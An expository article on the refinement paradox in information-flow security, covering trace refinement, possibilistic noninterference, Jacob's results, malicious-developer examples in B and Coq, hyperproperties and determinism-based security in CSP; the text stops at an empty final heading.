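# The refinement paradox in information-flow security

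## What are refinement, nondeterminism and noninterference?

Information-flow security studies what an observer can work out about secret data by watching a system run. The refinement paradox is that a specification can satisfy a definition of security while a program that correctly implements it leaks the secret. The computer scientist Jeremy Jacob pointed this out in the late 1980s. It looks like a paradox because most other requirements, once proved of a specification, also hold for every correct implementation. The concept of refinement comes from the theory of program development, and noninterference comes from the theory of confidentiality.

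### Specifications, traces and refinement

A trace is the record of one complete run of a system, but papers differ on what the record contains. In *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), it is the sequence of states the system passes through. In *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001), it is the sequence of events, such as messages sent and received. In *Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019), it contains only the states at the start and end.

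Lamport and Schneider (2021) give a 12-hour clock as a small example in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*. Its state is an hour and a minute. It reads 12:00 when plugged in, and each step advances it by one minute. These rules fix the first reading and each one after it, so every run goes through the same readings in the same order. If the rules instead let the clock start at any reading, a run could begin in 720 ways, and there would be at least 720 traces.

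A specification amounts to a set of traces, namely those it permits. An implementation also has a set of traces, namely those it can produce. An implementation I refines a specification S, written S ⊑ I, when S permits everything that I can do:

S ⊑ I exactly when traces(I) ⊆ traces(S)

Naumann and Ngo illustrate this with a specification that only requires a program to increase the number x by at least 2. If x starts at 10, it may end as 12, 13, 14 or anything higher. A design that adds either 3 or 5 refines this specification because its only possible results, 13 and 15, are both allowed. A program that always adds 3 refines the design, and it also refines the original specification because each step only removes traces.

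The specification and the program often use different terms. The specification may describe a queue where the program has an array, or characters on a screen where the program has pixels. Developers then define a translation from concrete runs to abstract ones and check inclusion on the translated runs. A system with no traces would refine every specification, so Clarkson and Schneider require a system to have at least one trace.

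Developers use refinement to build a large system in stages. They start from an abstract description of what the system should achieve, then settle how to achieve it one decision at a time. If refinement preserves a property, they can prove it once, for the abstract description, and need not prove it again. Otherwise, according to Mantel, repeating the proof after every design decision takes too much work, so developers leave the check until the end, when fixing a fault may mean blocking so much of the system's behaviour that the result is useless.

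### Why requirements on single traces survive

Take the requirement that a queue never exceeds its capacity. Anyone can judge it by looking at one trace at a time: either the queue overflows somewhere in that run or it does not. Let P be the set of all traces in which the queue stays within its capacity. A system meets the requirement when all its traces lie in P. Now suppose that the developers have proved this of the specification S, and that I refines S:

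traces(I) ⊆ traces(S) and traces(S) ⊆ P,
so traces(I) ⊆ P.

The argument applies beyond queues, because if a set contains no bad trace, no subset of it does either. Mantel states this as a theorem for every requirement of this form.

Many requirements have this form, including some security requirements. Clarkson and Schneider give the rules that a system may not write to the network after reading a file and that every operation must stay within the rights of the user who requested it. They also include the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. Although refinement only removes behaviour, it preserves even this requirement that something must happen, because their traces are infinite. A run in which some request waits forever is itself a trace outside P, so refining a system without such traces cannot introduce one.

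### Three kinds of choice

Nondeterminism means that more than one behaviour is permitted from the same starting point, with no probabilities given. Several behaviours may be permitted for different reasons, which a set of traces does not show. Refsdal, Runde and Stølen (2006), in *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams*, distinguish these reasons by what each requires of a finished system.

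Underspecification is a choice that the specification leaves to the developer. For example, a cash machine must deliver the money and return the card, but the specification may allow either order. The developer picks one, and the machine can always use it. Stølen (2021), in *Refinement II*, describes such alternatives as equivalent, in the sense that they serve the same purpose. An implementation must offer at least one of them.

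A choice made at run time is made anew in each run. For example, if a program simulates a coin flip, both heads and tails must remain possible in the finished program, and a version that always shows heads is wrong. Similarly, a password generator's output should be unpredictable to both the user and an attacker. Refsdal and colleagues call this inherent nondeterminism. Not every run-time choice requires all the alternatives to remain possible, however. When two processes share a processor, a scheduler repeatedly decides which of them goes next, and the specification may allow any order.

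Probabilistic choice specifies how likely each outcome must be. The specification of a fair coin requires heads half the time, so a coin that lands on heads in nine throws out of ten fails it, although the same coin satisfies a specification that requires only that both outcomes be possible. A gambling machine has to pay out sometimes, but less often than it keeps the money. Nondeterminism can also represent unknown probabilities. Refsdal and colleagues treat an inherently nondeterministic choice as a probabilistic one whose specification requires only that each alternative have a probability above zero.

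One specification can combine underspecification, required nondeterminism and probability. Suppose a program simulates a coin with a die, counting odd numbers as heads and even numbers as tails. Both heads and tails must remain possible at run time. Which odd or even number comes up is underspecified, so a loaded die that shows only 1 and 6 is a valid implementation. If the specification also gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, the loaded die must show 1 and 6 equally often.

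Refinement as trace inclusion does not distinguish the developer's choices from those made at run time, so it allows "tails" to be removed as readily as "card first". Refsdal and colleagues therefore use two operators, one for each kind of choice, and a refinement relation that requires the implementation to include a counterpart for every mandatory alternative. They observe that most specification languages do not make this distinction. In UML, the standard diagram notation for software, different groups probably use a single operator for both purposes.

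A resolver is whatever settles an open choice. A developer or compiler can resolve underspecification before the system runs, and a scheduler or user can resolve a choice while it runs.

### High and Low

In a hypothetical clinic, patients take numbered tickets from a machine in the waiting room, and a screen shows each number in turn with a room, either 1 or 2. A doctor elsewhere enters test results into the same computer system. The people in the waiting room may take tickets and read the screen, but they must not learn anyone's result.

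The doctor and the test results are usually called High, the part of the system that holds secrets. The people in the waiting room are called Low, the observer who must not learn those secrets. The flow policy is the rule for who may learn from whom. Here it permits information to pass from Low to High, since the doctor may see the ticket numbers, and forbids the reverse. In systems with more than two parties, the flow policy is a relation between all of them. Mantel notes that a ban on flow from one party to another can also be read as a guarantee of integrity, meaning that the first party cannot corrupt the second.

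Access control can stop the waiting-room screen from opening the file that holds the results, but it doesn't block every route by which High can affect Low. A University of Texas lecture, *Non-Interference*, points out that High can send a bit of information by writing to a file or by altering some attribute of the system that Low can detect. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, argues more generally that access control describes a mechanism, so it offers no guidance where the mechanism falls short, and that it is easy to construct systems that follow the rules exactly but are obviously insecure. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had proposed noninterference in 1982 to state the goal itself, without committing to a mechanism.

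### Noninterference for deterministic systems

The idea fits in a sentence: nothing that High does may influence what Low later sees. Goguen and Meseguer stated it for deterministic machines, in which a given sequence of actions always leads to the same state and the same outputs. Rushby's version of the definition works as follows. Take any sequence of actions α, some by High and some by Low. Form a second sequence, purge(α), by deleting all of High's actions. Start the machine twice from the same initial state, giving it α the first time and purge(α) the second. Then let Low perform one more action, a, and look at the output. The machine is secure if, for every α and every such a,

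output(α, then a) = output(purge(α), then a).

In the clinic, α might be "a patient takes ticket 17, the doctor enters a positive result, a patient takes ticket 18". The purged sequence contains only the two tickets. The screen must look the same after both sequences. If the screen also displayed "please see the pharmacist" after each positive result, the machine would fail the test.

Many programs take all their input at the start and give all their output at the end, and for these the definition becomes simpler. Write h for the secret, l for Low's input and f(h, l) for Low's output. Noninterference requires that, for all secrets h and h′ and every Low input l,

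f(h, l) = f(h′, l).

Noninterference requires that equal Low inputs give equal Low outputs, whatever the secret. Naumann and Ngo state the same condition in terms of traces, using a program with a secret variable hi and a public variable lo. Any two traces that start with the same value of lo must end with the same value of lo. A program that adds 1 to lo satisfies this condition. A program that copies hi into lo violates it, as does one that sets lo to 1 when hi is zero and to 2 otherwise, even though it never copies hi. A program that sets lo to hi minus hi satisfies the condition because the result is always zero. A program may therefore use the secret freely as long as the secret doesn't affect what Low sees.

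### Noninterference for nondeterministic systems

A nondeterministic system may have several possible outputs for the same inputs, so "the output is the same" becomes ambiguous. Lamport and Schneider distinguish two possible requirements. The first is that Low sees the same values in *every* pair of runs, one with High's commands and one without them. The second is that for every run with High's commands, there *exists* a run without them in which Low sees the same values. The two requirements coincide for deterministic commands, because there is only one run of each kind, but they differ for nondeterministic commands. The first rules out any variation that Low can see, even if it has nothing to do with High. The second allows variation, provided that whatever Low sees could also have occurred without High's commands.

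The possibilistic version of noninterference follows the more tolerant line. Let Out(h, l) be the set of Low outputs that are possible when the secret is h and Low's input is l. The requirement is that, for all h, h′ and l,

Out(h, l) = Out(h′, l).

Naumann and Ngo state noninterference in a form that seems weaker than equality of the output sets but is equivalent. They require that if some run from one starting state gives a certain final value of lo, then some run from any other starting state with the same initial lo gives that value too. This means that Out(h, l) is contained in Out(h′, l), and because h and h′ are arbitrary, the reverse inclusion also holds and the sets are equal. Meyers (2019), in *Secure Typed Languages*, spells out both directions and traces the idea, under the name nondeducibility, to work by Sutherland in 1987. Low can exclude no secret if every other secret could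 also have produced the result Low sees.

Naumann and Ngo supply an example small enough to check by hand. Both hi and lo are single bits. The program leaves hi alone and sets lo to either 0 or 1, with the choice left open. Its eight traces are these:

| hi and lo at the start | hi and lo at the end | Possible final values of lo |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 or 0, 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 or 0, 1 | 0 or 1 |
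| 1, 0 | 1, 0 or 1, 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 or 1, 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last column is the same in every row, so the program satisfies possibilistic noninterference. It does not satisfy the deterministic condition, because in the first row two runs from the same start end with different values of lo.

Suppose the clinic's specification lets the system send any patient to either room, whatever the test result. The possible displays for ticket 17 are then "17, room 1" and "17, room 2" for both a positive and a negative result, so someone who reads "17, room 2" can't rule out either result. The definition depends only on whether each display can occur, not on how likely it is.

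Unlike the queue requirement, noninterference cannot be satisfied or violated by a single trace. Whether a run in which patient 17 has a positive result and goes to room 2 is secure depends on which other runs the system has. This makes noninterference a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of traces, so there is no set P of acceptable traces to use in the argument about the queue. Mantel points out that the argument works only because meeting the requirement and refining the specification are both matters of inclusion. It therefore does not show that refinement preserves noninterference, and refinement can in fact break the possibilistic version.

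## How can a secure specification have an implementation that leaks?

The smallest example has a visible variable v, which Low can read, and a hidden variable h, which holds the secret. Both take their values from the same set T. The specification is "set v to any value in T". Low learns nothing about h from the result, because every value of v is possible whatever h is. The program "set v to h" refines this specification because h is in T, so the program does only what the specification permits. But Low can then read the secret from v. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2006) presents this pair of programs as the refinement paradox.

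A developer can introduce a leak without intending to. In the hypothetical clinic, the specification lets the system send any patient to either room. Suppose the developer sends patients with a positive result to room 2, because the equipment for further tests is there, and everyone else to room 1. Every patient still goes to room 1 or room 2, so the program is correct. But anyone in the waiting room who reads "17, room 2" can tell that patient 17 tested positive.

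*How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) gives a version of the paradox in which Low does not need to see any output. A specification sets a secret to one of two values, and a developer refines it to a program that always picks the same one. Anyone who knows the program then knows the secret. A password generator that always produces the same password has this fault. In this version, Low learns a value that the program chose, whereas "set v to h" reveals a value that existed before the program ran. The usual definitions of noninterference protect only secrets that exist beforehand.

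### A program with one secret bit

The program that Naumann and Ngo describe, which leaves the secret bit hi alone and sets the public bit lo to either 0 or 1, is small enough to show exactly which behaviours matter. With all eight of its traces, it satisfies possibilistic noninterference. Naumann and Ngo then delete four of them, one for each starting state:

| hi and lo at the start | Final lo before the deletion | Final lo after the deletion |
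|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

What remains is a refinement of the original that copies hi into lo.

Naumann and Ngo give only this one deletion, but the table shows that most deterministic refinements leak. A deterministic refinement keeps one final value in each of the four rows, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them. A secure one must give the same result in the two rows where lo starts at 0, and the same result in the two rows where lo starts at 1. That leaves two free choices, and so 2 × 2 = 4 secure programs: set lo to 0, set lo to 1, leave lo unchanged, and flip lo. Of the 12 that leak, four reveal hi in every run. The other eight reveal it for only one starting value of lo. For example, a program that sets lo to 1 only when both bits are 1 reveals hi if lo starts at 1 and nothing if lo starts at 0.

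Refinements may also leave some choices open. If the program must still produce a result from every starting state, each row can keep 0, 1 or both, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 refinements, including the original program. Of these, 3 × 3 = 9 are secure and 72 leak.

The share of deterministic refinements that are secure shrinks quickly as the secret grows. Suppose a program has a three-bit secret, no Low input and a one-bit output that the specification leaves open. It has 2⁸ = 256 deterministic refinements, one for each way of assigning outputs to the eight possible secrets, and only the two with a constant output are secure. These proportions are not the chance that a real developer will leak a secret, since developers do not choose programs at random and a constant output is often the easiest to write. But all 256 programs satisfy trace inclusion, so proving it does not show that a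 program is secure.

### Why removing behaviour can reveal a secret

Suppose hi and lo both start at 0, and lo ends at 0. Under the specification, Low cannot tell what hi is, because a run with hi at 1 could also have left lo at 0. The program that copies hi into lo doesn't allow that other run, so Low sees the same 0 but can now conclude that hi is 0. The specification was secure only because it allowed other runs that Low could have confused with this one, and the implementation removed them.

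Possibilistic noninterference needs certain runs to exist, but refinement doesn't guarantee that any particular run will survive.

Removing a single behaviour can be enough to cause a leak in some runs. Mantel gives an example with three events, two that Low can see and one that belongs to High. The specification allows each event to happen at most once, in any order. A developer then restricts the order so that one of the Low events can happen only after the other Low event or after High's event. In the clinic, for example, the screen might refresh only after a patient takes a ticket or the doctor enters a result. If the screen refreshes when nobody has taken a ticket, the people in the waiting room know that the doctor has entered a result, even though the screen never displays anything about it.

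A set of traces also does not always show what a choice may depend on. Suppose one program sets v to 0 or 1 and then h to 0 or 1, while another makes the same choices in the opposite order. In the first program, v is set before h, so it seems that v cannot reveal the new value of h. But both programs have the same four possible results. If traces record only the states at the start and end, the two programs are the same specification, and "set h to 0 or 1, then set v to h" refines both.

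### What Jacob showed

Jeremy Jacob published his work on the problem in two papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, *Security Specifications* (1988) and *On the Derivation of Secure Components* (1989). Morgan (2006) credits the 1988 paper with the paradox itself, while McIver (2009), in *The Secret Art of Computer Programming*, cites it for the claim that classical refinement is inadequate where security matters. Mantel calls the 1989 paper the common reference for the claim that information-flow control is incompatible with refinement, and summarises its two main results.

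Systems can be ranked by trace inclusion, which is the refinement order, or by how little a given observer can infer from them, which is a security ordering. Jacob found that the security ordering is in general neither monotonic nor anti-monotonic with respect to refinement, so removing behaviours from a system can make it either less or more secure.

Refining the one-bit program can introduce a leak and then remove it. Suppose lo starts at 0. In the original program, lo can end as 0 or 1 for either value of hi, so Low learns nothing. The first refinement deletes the run in which hi is 1 and lo ends as 0. The program now leaks, because if Low sees a 0, hi must be 0. The second refinement deletes the run in which hi is 0 and lo ends as 0. Now lo always ends as 1, so the program is secure again. A developer therefore can't determine whether the finished program will leak by checking whether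 a partly refined version does.

Jacob's other result concerns systems with several observers. Each observer has a separate security ordering, and an improvement in one can be a deterioration in another, so developers cannot deal with the observers independently. A hypothetical clinic with two lamps illustrates this. Patients in the waiting room see only one lamp, visitors in the corridor see only the other, and neither group may learn a patient's test result. Everyone knows which combinations the system can produce:

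| Stage | Possible lamps for a negative result | Possible lamps for a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | both off, or both on | both off, or only the corridor lamp on |
| After securing the waiting room | both off | both off, or only the corridor lamp on |
| After securing the corridor as well | both off | both off |

In the original system, the corridor lamp can be on or off for either result, so visitors there learn nothing. But the waiting-room lamp comes on only for a negative result, so it reveals the result whenever it is on. The developer can stop this leak by deleting the combination in which both lamps are on. The corridor lamp then comes on only for a positive result, so the repair creates a leak in the corridor. Also deleting the combination in which only the corridor lamp is on makes the system secure for both groups, but then neither lamp ever comes on.

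According to Mantel, Jacob's 1989 paper proposed a method of this general kind. Developers first refine a specification until they can implement it directly. They then delete traces to make it secure for one observer, and repeat this for the others. Mantel objects that the process may never finish and that the resulting system may not be useful. The method also secures a specification only after refinement, so anyone who used it during development would have to re-examine the whole specification at every step.

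### Leaks with a proof of correctness

Security engineers also have to consider a developer who wants to leak a secret. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, imagine one who hides a leak in a system and delivers the system with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Most of their examples use B, a method in which developers write a specification as an abstract machine, refine it in steps until it is a program, and prove each step correct.

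A simple example is a machine with no variables and a single operation that returns either true or false. One obvious refinement always returns true, and another always returns false. A malicious developer instead adds a variable that initially holds a private key as a number. Each call returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number, rounding down. Every answer meets the specification, but each call reveals one binary digit of the key, so a 256-bit key would take 256 calls. The specification doesn't mention the key, so anyone who checked only the specification's variables for leaks would find no secret to protect.

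Another example is a login manager that stores a password for each account. One operation lists the existing accounts. Its specification doesn't mention passwords, but this doesn't guarantee that the operation won't reveal any, because the specification leaves the order of the list open. The malicious developer sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a chosen guess, and in descending order otherwise. As long as there are at least two accounts, the order reveals whether the password comes before the guess. The developer can then narrow down the password by changing the guess and calling the operation again. If each call halved the number of candidates, 38 calls would be enough to find any of the about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters.

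The specification could instead require ascending order, which would leave the developer no choice about the result. Jaeger and Hardin consider this an impractical way to ensure confidentiality. B cannot express the requirement that a specification leave no choices open, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a specification meets that requirement. A later refinement can also reintroduce choices, for instance by storing a set as a list, which has an order.

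They also try a weaker condition, which requires the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts. The password can no longer affect the final list, but the developer can still make the operation wait for 10 or 20 units of time, depending on how the password compares with the guess. The developer can also write an encoded password into the output variable and then overwrite it with the correct list, which leaks the password if anyone can observe the variable in between. B accepts both programs as refinements because it compares only the final results.

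Specifications that do not cover every case leave the most room for leaks. Jaeger and Hardin illustrate this in Coq, a proof assistant in which developers write programs and prove theorems about them. They specify a function that returns the first element of a list of numbers. For an empty list, the specification requires only that the result be a number, so the developer can make the function return a secret number. In a stricter version, callers must supply a proof that the list is not empty. But Coq discards these proofs when it produces executable code, so both versions can yield the same program, which returns the secret whenever it receives an empty list.

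A file system written in B has a similar gap. The specification describes what happens when a user reads an existing file, but not when the file doesn't exist. In that case, the malicious version creates a file containing confidential data that only a user invented by the developer can read. It also leaves the file count unchanged, so the new file is practically invisible to the rest of the system.

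If a specification leaves a case open, it permits every result for every secret, so possibilistic noninterference holds automatically in that case. Jaeger and Hardin therefore recommend that a specification cover every case and that the program itself check any conditions on its use. In B, an IF makes this check and a precondition does not. If a caller violates a precondition, anything may happen, but if the condition of an IF is false and there is no alternative branch, the program must do nothing.

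These leaks can also arise in systems without the built-in refinement of methods such as B. Jaeger and Hardin reproduce the problem in one such system, Coq, with a specification of truth values. The specification requires two distinct values, true and false, and an equality relation under which every value equals one of them. It also declares a function from truth values to truth values, with no further condition on the function.

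Jaeger and Hardin implement the booleans with all the natural numbers instead of the obvious two values. Even numbers count as false and odd numbers as true. Their function uses the size of the number to select one of four behaviours: always return false, always return true, return the input unchanged, or reverse it. The numbers 0 and 2 both count as false, but the function returns false for 0 and true for 2. A developer can therefore store information in the choice between numbers that the specification treats as equal, and use it to change later results. The leak depends on the freedom to choose an implementation, which Coq provides, although it is not called refinement there.

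Code review or testing might catch such tricks. Jaeger and Hardin reply that people expect formal methods to reduce the need for both, and that real malicious code is much harder to spot than their deliberately simple examples.

### Is it really a paradox?

McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, write that the refinement paradox is "of course not a paradox" and only shows that refinement is relative. Speed is also desirable, but ordinary refinement does not preserve it, so a slow program can be a correct implementation. In the more general definition in Morgan's 2009 paper, an implementation refines a specification when it preserves every good property *of a kind chosen beforehand*. If that kind covers only which results may occur, there is no reason to expect the implementation to keep a secret.

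This argument is sound, but the comparison with speed makes the failure look less surprising than it is. A set of traces usually contains no information about speed, so nobody could have proved that the specification was fast. In contrast, developers can define possibilistic noninterference using the same traces as refinement and prove that the specification satisfies it, yet still lose it in a refinement step that they have also proved correct. The simulated coin is a closer comparison because its traces show that both heads and tails are possible, and refinement can still remove one of them.

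Jaeger and Hardin also suggest that "paradox" may be an overstatement. They argue that refinement concerns only a program's inputs and outputs, whereas confidentiality can be understood as a limit on *how* the program produces its results. This explains the delays in the login example, but not why refinement fails to preserve noninterference, since the definition of noninterference also refers only to inputs and outputs. For example, the program that sets lo to hi minus hi satisfies the definition even though it uses the secret.

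Their better argument is that refinement preserves the properties a specification describes, but not the properties of the specification itself. In the smallest example, the specification describes one property, that v ends up with a value in T, and "set v to h" preserves it. The specification also allows v to end up with any value in T, whatever h is, but this is a property of the specification as a whole, and an implementation need not share it.

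Even if "paradox" is the wrong name and there is no contradiction to resolve, developers still have to change either their definition of security or their notion of refinement. The computer scientist Bill Roscoe faulted the definition, arguing that a process that may behave insecurely was never secure. Morgan instead changed refinement so that it preserves Low's ignorance.

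## Which definitions of security survive every refinement?

A definition of security survives refinement if deleting traces from a secure system never makes it insecure. This is always true of definitions that only forbid certain traces from occurring together. It is usually false of definitions that require certain traces to exist, such as possibilistic noninterference, because a developer may delete a required trace. Most of the definitions that survive are strict enough to reject a system that can show Low more than one result for the same Low input, even if the variation has nothing to do with a secret.

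### Forbidding traces and requiring them

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty H, such as noninterference, as a set of sets of traces. Each member of H is the complete trace set of one acceptable system, so a system with trace set T meets the requirement exactly when T ∈ H. Requirements on single traces fit this definition too: if P is the set of acceptable traces, H contains every subset of P. In general, though, H can contain T without containing all the subsets of T. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if this never happens:

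if T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ∈ H.

When refinement is trace inclusion, the subset-closed requirements are exactly those that every refinement preserves.

Any requirement of the form "no two traces together do X" survives every refinement. If a set of traces T meets the requirement and T′ is a subset of T, then any two traces in T′ are also in T, so they do not together do X, and T′ meets the requirement too. Noninterference for deterministic programs has this form, where "do X" means "start with the same Low input and end with different Low outputs". The same proof works for three traces or any other number.

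A smaller system can fail a requirement of the form "for every trace there must exist another related to it in a certain way". Suppose T contains only t and t′, and each is the trace that the other needs. Deleting t′ leaves t without its partner, so the requirement fails. Not every requirement of this form breaks, since the remaining traces may still supply what is needed. But the proof for forbidden pairs no longer applies, because it relied on every trace in T′ already being in T, and this failure comes from a trace that T′ lacks.

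Possibilistic noninterference has this form, since it requires each result to have a matching trace for every other secret. Clarkson and Schneider also consider generalized noninterference, a version for systems that exchange many inputs and outputs with their users. For any traces t₁ and t₂, it requires a trace t₃ with the High inputs of t₁ and the Low events of t₂. Suppose High enters 0 or 1, Low then sees 0 or 1, and all four combinations are possible. This system meets the requirement. If a developer deletes the trace in which High enters 0 and Low sees 1, the system still has a trace in which both values are 0 and another in which both are 1. Combining High's input from the first with Low's output from the second gives the deleted trace, so the system no longer meets the requirement.

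McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* shows that possibilistic security properties in general are closure properties. If a system has certain traces, it must also have the traces that result from interleaving them in a prescribed way. A developer may have to add traces to make a system secure in this sense, but refinement only allows deleting them.

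Requirements that have nothing to do with secrets can fail for the same reason. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a requirement that the mean response time over all runs must not exceed one second. Suppose a system has two runs, with response times of 0.4 and 1.4 seconds. The mean is 0.9 seconds, so the system complies. If a developer deletes the faster run, the mean rises to 1.4 seconds and the system no longer complies.

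Clarkson and Schneider also identify a large class of requirements that survive refinement, which they call hypersafety. A requirement belongs to this class if every violation can be proved from a finite number of unfinished runs, whatever happens later in those runs or in others. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share in each run. It must never output all k shares across its runs, and k runs are enough to prove a violation. Any evidence against a refinement is also evidence against the original system, so if a system meets a hypersafety requirement, all its refinements do too. Hypersafety does not include every subset-closed requirement. For example, the rule that every request must eventually get a response survives refinement, but no finite observation can prove a violation because the response might still come.

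If two runs are enough to prove a violation, developers can also use ordinary verification methods. They join a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables and treat the pair as one program. Noninterference then becomes a requirement on each trace of the pair. If the Low variables of the two copies agree at the start, they must agree at the end. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this reduction works for any fixed number of runs. It doesn't work for possibilistic noninterference, because no finite set of runs shows that a required run is missing.

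### How strict must a surviving definition be?

It is easy to show how much a refinement-closed definition has to reject when programs take all their input at the start and give all their output at the end. Assume that there are at least two possible secrets and that the definition rejects every deterministic program whose Low output depends on the secret, as any reasonable definition should. Suppose a program can give two different outputs, v and w, for the same Low input.

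Suppose a program has two different possible outputs, v and w. If v is possible with one secret and w with another, a developer can refine the program so that it always gives v for the first secret and w for the second, which leaks. If v and w are possible only with the same secret h, then any output u that is possible with another secret h′ differs from v. The developer can make the program always give v for h and u for h′, which also leaks. A refinement-closed definition must therefore reject the original program in both cases.

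The remaining definition is observational determinism, which requires that Low's inputs alone determine what Low observes. It forbids certain pairs of traces, and refinement cannot add traces, so if a program satisfies it, all its refinements do too. For programs of this kind, it is therefore the most permissive definition that survives refinement and still catches deterministic leaks. Of the nine secure refinements of the program with one secret bit, only the four deterministic ones satisfy observational determinism. The other five are secure, but a developer could refine each of them into a program that leaks.

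In the hypothetical clinic, a fixed rule that sends odd tickets to room 1 and even tickets to room 2 would satisfy observational determinism. A rule that sends each patient to whichever room is free would not, unless the people in the waiting room could use what they already knew to work out which room was free. This rule fails the definition even if test results don't affect how long each room stays occupied.

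### Making Low's view deterministic

Bill Roscoe and his colleagues developed determinism-based security in CSP, a notation for processes that communicate through events. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf (1994), in *Non-interference through Determinism*, said the standard approach was to write a security model separately from the description of what the system should do, then prove that the two corresponded. They instead expressed security in the same notation as the system. Roscoe (1995), in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, argued that the best type of confidentiality property is that Low's view is deterministic.

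Only a few symbols are needed to follow the idea:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| STOP | a process that does nothing |
| a → P | perform the event a, then behave like P |
| P □ Q | offer the users a choice between P and Q |
| P ⊓ Q | behave like P or like Q, with the users having no say |
| h, l | an event that belongs to High, and one that belongs to Low |

The symbol ⊓ marks an open choice, whether a developer or the running system settles it.

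Traces in CSP are sequences of events, but they don't show everything that Low can notice. The processes l → STOP and (l → STOP) ⊓ STOP have the same traces, the empty one and the one that contains only l. But if Low tries to perform l, the first process always allows it and the second may refuse. CSP therefore also records failures. A failure is a pair (tr, X) such that after the trace tr, the process can reach a state in which it has no internal steps available and refuses every event in the set X. Every trace and failure of a refinement must also belong to the specification, so the refinement can't refuse an event that the specification guarantees.

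A process is deterministic if there is no trace tr and event a such that, after tr, the process can either perform a or refuse it.

Lazy abstraction turns the description of a whole process into a description of what Low can see. Write H for the set of High's events, L for the set of Low's events, and tr \ H for the trace tr with High's events deleted. In the formulation that Lowe (2004), in *Semantic models for information flow*, gives, the abstracted process has these failures:

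{ (tr \ H, X) : (tr, X ∩ L) ∈ failures(P) }.

Each failure of the lazy abstraction comes from a failure of the original process, with High's events deleted from the trace because Low cannot see them. High's events may appear in the refusal set whether or not the process refused them. The abstraction is "lazy" because High may be idle, so the system may wait for High indefinitely. The system is secure if the resulting process is deterministic. The definition applies only to processes that cannot take internal steps forever.

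Take Lowe's process P1 = h → l → STOP, in which Low can perform l only after High has performed h. In the clinic, h might be the doctor entering a test result and l the screen refreshing. The process passes through three states:

| Real trace so far | What Low has seen | Can l happen next? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | no |
| h | nothing | yes |
| h, then l | l | no |

In the first two rows, Low has seen the same thing, but l is possible in only one of them. The abstracted process is therefore nondeterministic, and P1 is insecure. By contrast, P2 = (h → l → STOP) □ (l → STOP) lets Low perform l once, whether or not High has performed h. Low's view of P2 is deterministic, so P2 is secure. Mullins's *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference* describes the method roughly as turning High's actions into nondeterministic choices. If the result is still deterministic, those actions made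 no difference to Low.

This definition survives refinement for the reason given in the proof about forbidden pairs of traces. Lazy abstraction treats each failure separately, so if every failure of Q is also a failure of P, every failure of Q's abstraction is also a failure of P's abstraction. The same is true of traces. Determinism only forbids a process from having both a trace in which an event happens and a failure in which the process refuses that event at the same point, and removing traces and failures cannot create such a pair.

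Roscoe also varied the abstraction to suit different assumptions, for example to distinguish inputs from outputs. This distinction can change whether P1 counts as secure. If h is an action that High may or may not take, Low learns from l whether High took it. If h is a message that the system always sends and High cannot block, l will always follow, so Low learns nothing from it. Under lazy abstraction alone, P1 would still count as insecure, because lazy abstraction assumes that High can delay every event.

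### Systems on which the definitions disagree

Lowe compares determinism with several older definitions. One of them is Ryan's, which Lowe calls failures-invariance. It requires that after any two traces that differ only in High's events, Low must have the same possible events and the same possible refusals. It correctly rejects P1 and accepts P2, but it also accepts this process:

Q1 = h → (l → STOP ⊓ STOP) □ (l → STOP ⊓ STOP).

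In Q1, Low may or may not be able to perform l, whether or not High has performed h. Q1 therefore satisfies failures-invariance, which compares only these possibilities. But Q1 contains two separate open choices, and a developer can settle them differently. If the developer allows l after h and forbids it otherwise, the result is h → l → STOP □ STOP. Since STOP offers nothing, this is the same process as P1, which leaks. Q1 fails the determinism condition before any refinement because Low's event l can be either possible or impossible.

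The process LEAK repeatedly takes a value from High and passes it to Low. CHAOS can perform any event at any time or refuse them all. LEAK ⊓ CHAOS may behave as either, so Lowe considers it insecure. But CHAOS can do anything LEAK can do and refuse anything LEAK can refuse. Adding LEAK as an alternative therefore adds no traces or failures, so the standard model of CSP treats LEAK ⊓ CHAOS and CHAOS as the same process.

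Any definition that depends only on traces and failures must therefore accept both or reject both. Failures-invariance accepts them, because under CHAOS every Low event is always possible and always refusable, whatever High has done. Determinism rejects them for the same reason. As a specification, CHAOS permits a developer to deliver LEAK, which is a reason to reject it even though doing so may seem harsh if one imagines a machine that behaves randomly.

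Another way to detect the leak in LEAK ⊓ CHAOS is to check individual states instead of the process as a whole. Forster's local noninterference, which Lowe also examines, requires that no High event in any reachable state change what Low can do or refuse from then on. LEAK is a reachable state of LEAK ⊓ CHAOS and fails this test, so the test finds the leak even though other behaviour would hide it. But Q1 passes, because the open choice after h looks to Low just like the one before it, and the test does not account for the fact that a developer might settle the two choices differently.

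Determinism also rejects systems that cannot leak. Lowe's simplest example is

P3 = l → STOP ⊓ l′ → STOP,

where l and l′ are two different events that belong to Low. High does nothing in P3, so High has no means of influencing which of them Low can perform. But Low's view is nondeterministic, so determinism counts P3 as insecure. The earlier argument that a surviving definition must reject all visible variation does not apply here, because it assumed at least two possible secrets and P3 has none. This rejection is therefore a fault of the particular definition, and a refinement-closed definition could avoid it. Lowe went on to build a more detailed model of CSP that keeps track of how each open choice is settled.

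### Observational determinism for concurrent programs

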